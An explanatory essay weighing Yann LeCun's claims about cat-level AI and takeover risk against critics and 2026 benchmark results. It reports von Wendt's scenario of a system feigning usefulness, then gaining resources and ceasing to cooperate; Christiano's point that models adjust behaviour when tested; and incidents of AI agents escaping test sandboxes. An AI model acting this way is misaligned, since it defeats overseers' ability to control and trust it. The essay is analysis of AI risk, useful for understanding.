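LeCun's other argument, about the wish to dominate, would hold even if machines were already smarter than us. He expects humans to remain the "apex species", according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He argues that evolution gave some of us a drive to dominate because we are a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees and wolves have it too, while orangutans, which LeCun describes as clever but not social, do not. Leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, and most of those employees have no wish to take over. He would design AI to be like those employees.

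Karl von Wendt, a writer on AI risk, replied that a machine can come to dominate without wanting to. When two agents' goals conflict, each gains by prevailing over the other, and the one that better predicts the effects of its actions will usually win. The conflict may not be visible, because a clever system could make itself useful, wait for people to hand it more decisions and resources, and stop cooperating later. Von Wendt noted that many dictators began as loyal subordinates.

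LeCun is surely right that intelligence alone does not create a desire for power, but instrumental convergence does not depend on such a desire. It implies only that an agent with goals will often have a reason to seek control. Other reasons can outweigh that one, for example if the agent wants people to be able to correct it. LeCun has said that machines would have to be "specifically designed" to take over and that we will obviously design them not to. That assumes someone knows how to design an obedient machine, a problem Byrnes found unsolved in LeCun's proposal for the intrinsic cost.

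The same disagreement affects how they interpret recent events. When asked about the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, LeCun answered, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He found this reassuring because it meant they had no ambitions of their own. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence would find the same behavior worrying, because a system that sticks to its assigned task may treat people as obstacles.

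### Would anyone stop in time?

In April 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. At worst, LeCun wrote, nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". He also pointed to corporate law as evidence that societies already know how to control powerful entities.

Yudkowsky answered that a corporation is a poor model of a superhuman mind because "humans really scale very poorly". He doubted that all of Meta's employees put together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team of chess players advised by strong young masters, which fits Yudkowsky's point. Organisations do far outperform individuals at building cars or fighting wars, because many people can act at once. When LeCun accused him of scaremongering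 that harmed teenagers, Yudkowsky replied that Facebook had itself contributed to plenty of teenage depression, which also cast doubt on how well the law restrains companies.

One reader of the exchange said LeCun might mean either "There is no threat" or "We will see the threat and stop." The first claim would make precautions pointless, but the second would make it important to measure what AI systems can do and to have institutions able to halt them. On the second reading, LeCun and many of his critics ought to want similar things, and they differ mainly over how much warning there will be and whether a company like Meta would stop.

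Christiano's lectures gave several reasons to expect too little warning. Gibbs reports that models can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may say little about what they do afterwards. A government that tried to shut down a hostile system might face a public unsure whether to blame AI, the companies or the government itself. Christiano also told Patel that a powerful system could be stolen or leaked even if the company held it back, so not deploying a system is weaker protection than not building it. When he joined the OpenAI board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

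LeCun opposed the 2026 calls for a slowdown because he thinks today's systems are too weak to need one. He told Forlini that the year's incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, adding that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right about the causes, but his 2023 assurance depends on labs like these recognising an unsafe system and keeping it contained.

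## Has AI caught up with the cat?

AI has progressed at very different speeds on the abilities LeCun sees in cats. Systems that work on a computer can now reason and plan far better than any cat, but those that control robots are still well behind cats.

### Reasoning and planning on a computer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people, and times the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Software work that takes a person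 27 hours requires making a plan, testing it and changing it.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than other skilled people by about as much as individuals differ from one another. The 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

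A more serious objection is that real work is messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons people project from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, according to Naam, the projections were 33 times what OpenAI had measured and 41 times what Google had. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made most of their recent gains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check, and it is hard to write a check for good judgement. But these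 are shortfalls against people, so they don't show that AI is less smart than a cat, which can't do these tasks either.

Mathematics is easier to check. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to the conjecture, if cutting a single line in a network of points and lines never separates one part from another, you can choose a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. Nobody had found a proof before, so the model cannot have retrieved one. LeCun's remark in Dubai that LLMs could not yet invent anything is therefore out of date.

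The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to what LeCun means by planning, because the player has to find out how an unfamiliar world works. Its two-dimensional puzzle games are played in turns and come with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player must explore, work out the goal, build a model that predicts what each move will do, and use it to plan. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, again only with the adapted setup.

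GPT-6 Astra did this by writing notes in its own shorthand for each game. In one, it noted the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts, then listed what each control did. ARC Prize calls these notes "compact symbolic world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed models of this kind. He called the result "extraordinarily vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

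The result is awkward for LeCun, though less than it seems. A system of the kind he calls a dead end built a model of the effects of its own actions and used it to plan. But each move in these games has an exact, repeatable effect and the player has unlimited time to think, whereas a cat on a wet windowsill has limited time and can't predict exactly what its movements will do.

### What agents remember

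GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, about thirty points below its score on the adapted one. On the standard setup, the model keeps its saved notes but loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. When OpenAI made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model's score tripled. With the changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup.

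ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, it scored above 98% at both levels. Apparently the extra effort mostly made up for earlier reasoning that the standard setup had not preserved.

A cat stalking a bird keeps its train of thought from one step to the next, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with an animal's. The lower score is still informative because it reflects how well the model can predict what it will need to know later.

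An agent's memory between sessions is mostly text, such as notes, files and summaries of earlier conversations, which its software gives back to it the next time. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. An agent can therefore record where it found a bug and look that up a year later, which no cat could do. But it does not get better with practice unless somebody can put the improvement into words or the developer trains the model again. A cat improves without either, for example by pushing harder after it has twice fallen short of a shelf.

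### The object on the table

LeCun made one prediction about LLMs that is specific enough to check. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he asked listeners to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

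The prediction failed within a year or so. The first version of ChatGPT, released that November and trained on text, could explain that an object resting on a table moves when the table does. GPT-4 did so easily the following March. Their training text mostly predated the interview, so they were not simply repeating LeCun's example.

LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down, but he was wrong to think that a network could learn it only from a sentence that stated it. People do write about coffee that spills when somebody bumps the table and plates that slide off a tilted tray. A network that learns to predict thousands of such passages picks up something general about objects and what holds them up.

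LeCun could reply that describing a pushed table is easier than watching one and knowing what should happen next. Researchers have tested that too.

### Tests made for animals and babies

In 2019 researchers released Animal-AI, a simulated arena that tests programs on tasks taken from animal experiments. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested LLMs in it in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024). The model steers a ball around a square arena, 40 times as wide as the ball, looking for green and yellow spheres that stand for food. Red spheres reduce its score and end the attempt, and the score also falls with time. In the first of ten levels the model only has to reach the food, in the eighth it must remember food that has gone out of sight, and in the tenth it must use tools to get the food.

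At each turn the model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands to move the ball a given distance or turn it by a given angle. Another command let the model describe what it saw and think about what to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each tried 40 tasks three times. The 59 children aged six to ten who had done the same tasks in an earlier study did better than the models.

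The models were handicapped because they saw nothing while a command was under way, and the ball's momentum carried it further than they had intended. A model that loses to a ten-year-old is not necessarily worse than a cat, since the cats in the experiments on hidden objects and crossed strings failed at problems much like those in the eighth and tenth levels.

A second test is based on the work on babies' surprise at impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 short videos, made with a game engine and arranged in sets of four. In one set a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick in the way, and the ball either hits it and changes course or passes straight through it. The other two have no brick, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course for no reason. Each path is possible in one pair and impossible in the other, so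 a program cannot succeed by learning that certain movements look odd. It also has to keep track of things it can't see, because something blocks the view for part of every video.

The researchers asked language models whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they used prediction error to measure surprise. People rated the same videos on a four-point scale. Guessing would give a score of 50% on IntPhys 2.

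| | IntPhys 2, main set | Original IntPhys, with simpler scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| People | 96.4% | not given |

These are each model's best results, in most cases from about a dozen runs, which favors the models. In mid-2025, LeCun was right that LLMs could hardly tell possible events from impossible ones on video, but the systems built on his ideas were barely better in realistic scenes. In July 2026 he said that AMI's video models could already spot impossible events, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. V-JEPA could also do that, but only in simple scenes.

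All the models in both studies are now old. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, so results from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how the models of December 2026 would do.

### Robots and driverless cars

LeCun's best evidence now comes from robotics. In the same July talk at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he pointed out that there were no Level 5 self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can.

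Level 5 is the top of engineers' scale for automated driving. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 car also drives itself, but only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo, Google's sister company, has for years carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, which is Level 4. LeCun's statement is therefore correct, but it leaves out a lot. A driverless car that gets through San Francisco must predict what cyclists and pedestrians are about to do, so it has a working model of one part of the physical world, much as a cat has a good model of prey. But it can't learn to drive almost anywhere from 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can.

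He presumably meant general-purpose domestic robots, since robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years. The gap is wider for these robots. Even the better of the two robot arm systems in Meta's October tests failed nearly half the time at picking something up and placing it. That is only one step in loading a dishwasher, and the arm did not have to move through a house to get there.

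LeCun uses Moravec's paradox to explain the contrast. It is the observation that tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines. In Paris in February 2025 he said that language, chess and Go had turned out to be relatively easy, while the things people and animals do without thinking are "actually very complicated" (IBM). Practice is also much easier for software. A coding agent can run a program a thousand times in an afternoon, but when a robot drops a glass, somebody has to sweep up and fetch another.

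Some who doubt that LeCun's remedy is new agree that it is hard to get right. Stuart Russell told IBM that AI had used world models since the 1950s, and that proposing them was about as novel as suggesting that mathematics might help physics. He added that a single, uniform world model makes planning hopeless, like planning a holiday by working out 800 million muscle movements in advance. People avoid this by planning at many levels of detail, and LeCun's stack of world models is meant to do the same. Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, thought it realistic to build AI that develops its own world models, "but we don't yet know how". LeCun has since raised a reported $1 billion to work on the problem.

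### Did LeCun narrow the claim?

In February 2025, LeCun was still talking about AI in general when he said in Paris, "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence." In July 2026 he wrote that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. That October, in Seoul, he made his exception for mathematics and software. 박 reports that he also called for a completely new kind of AI that would let robots do things nobody had trained them to do. These remarks look like a retreat from a claim about AI to one about robots, especially since his 2023 slides had listed mathematics among the things LLMs were not good for.

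There is a good case that LeCun did not retreat. He was already talking about bodies and prey in 2022, and in 2023 he granted that AI could pass the bar exam while complaining that it could not load a dishwasher. At the RAISE Summit he said "machine", not "robot". Most of a cat's skills are physical, so a robot is the obvious thing to compare it with. Engineers can put any AI model in control of a robot, so if a model had a cat's understanding of the physical world, somebody could probably build a robot that showed it.

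LeCun's comparison has changed little, but he has had to give up some of the claims he once made with it. In February 2024 he said that cats remember, plan and reason much better than the biggest LLMs. The claim about reasoning is now plainly false, and the one about planning is true only when the plan involves moving about in the world. He is still right about physical skill and partly right about memory, where agents keep facts better than cats do but learn less from practice.

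His view of containment has shifted more. In June 2023 he called it "preposterous" that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that escaped their control. According to Fortune (2023), he trusted humans not to be "stupid enough" to give great power to systems that nobody had thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. When AI agents got out of their sandboxes in 2026, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and blamed them on the labs' poor security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise blamed one of the incidents on the company's management. But Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI had made the same complaint about the labs' security that week, calling it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

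In his explanation, LeCun also assumes that the agents were good enough with software to get through the leaks. Eleven days later, in Seoul, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He had earlier thought such models were uncontrollable but harmless. He still calls them too weak to control humanity, but he now relies more on engineers to restrain them.
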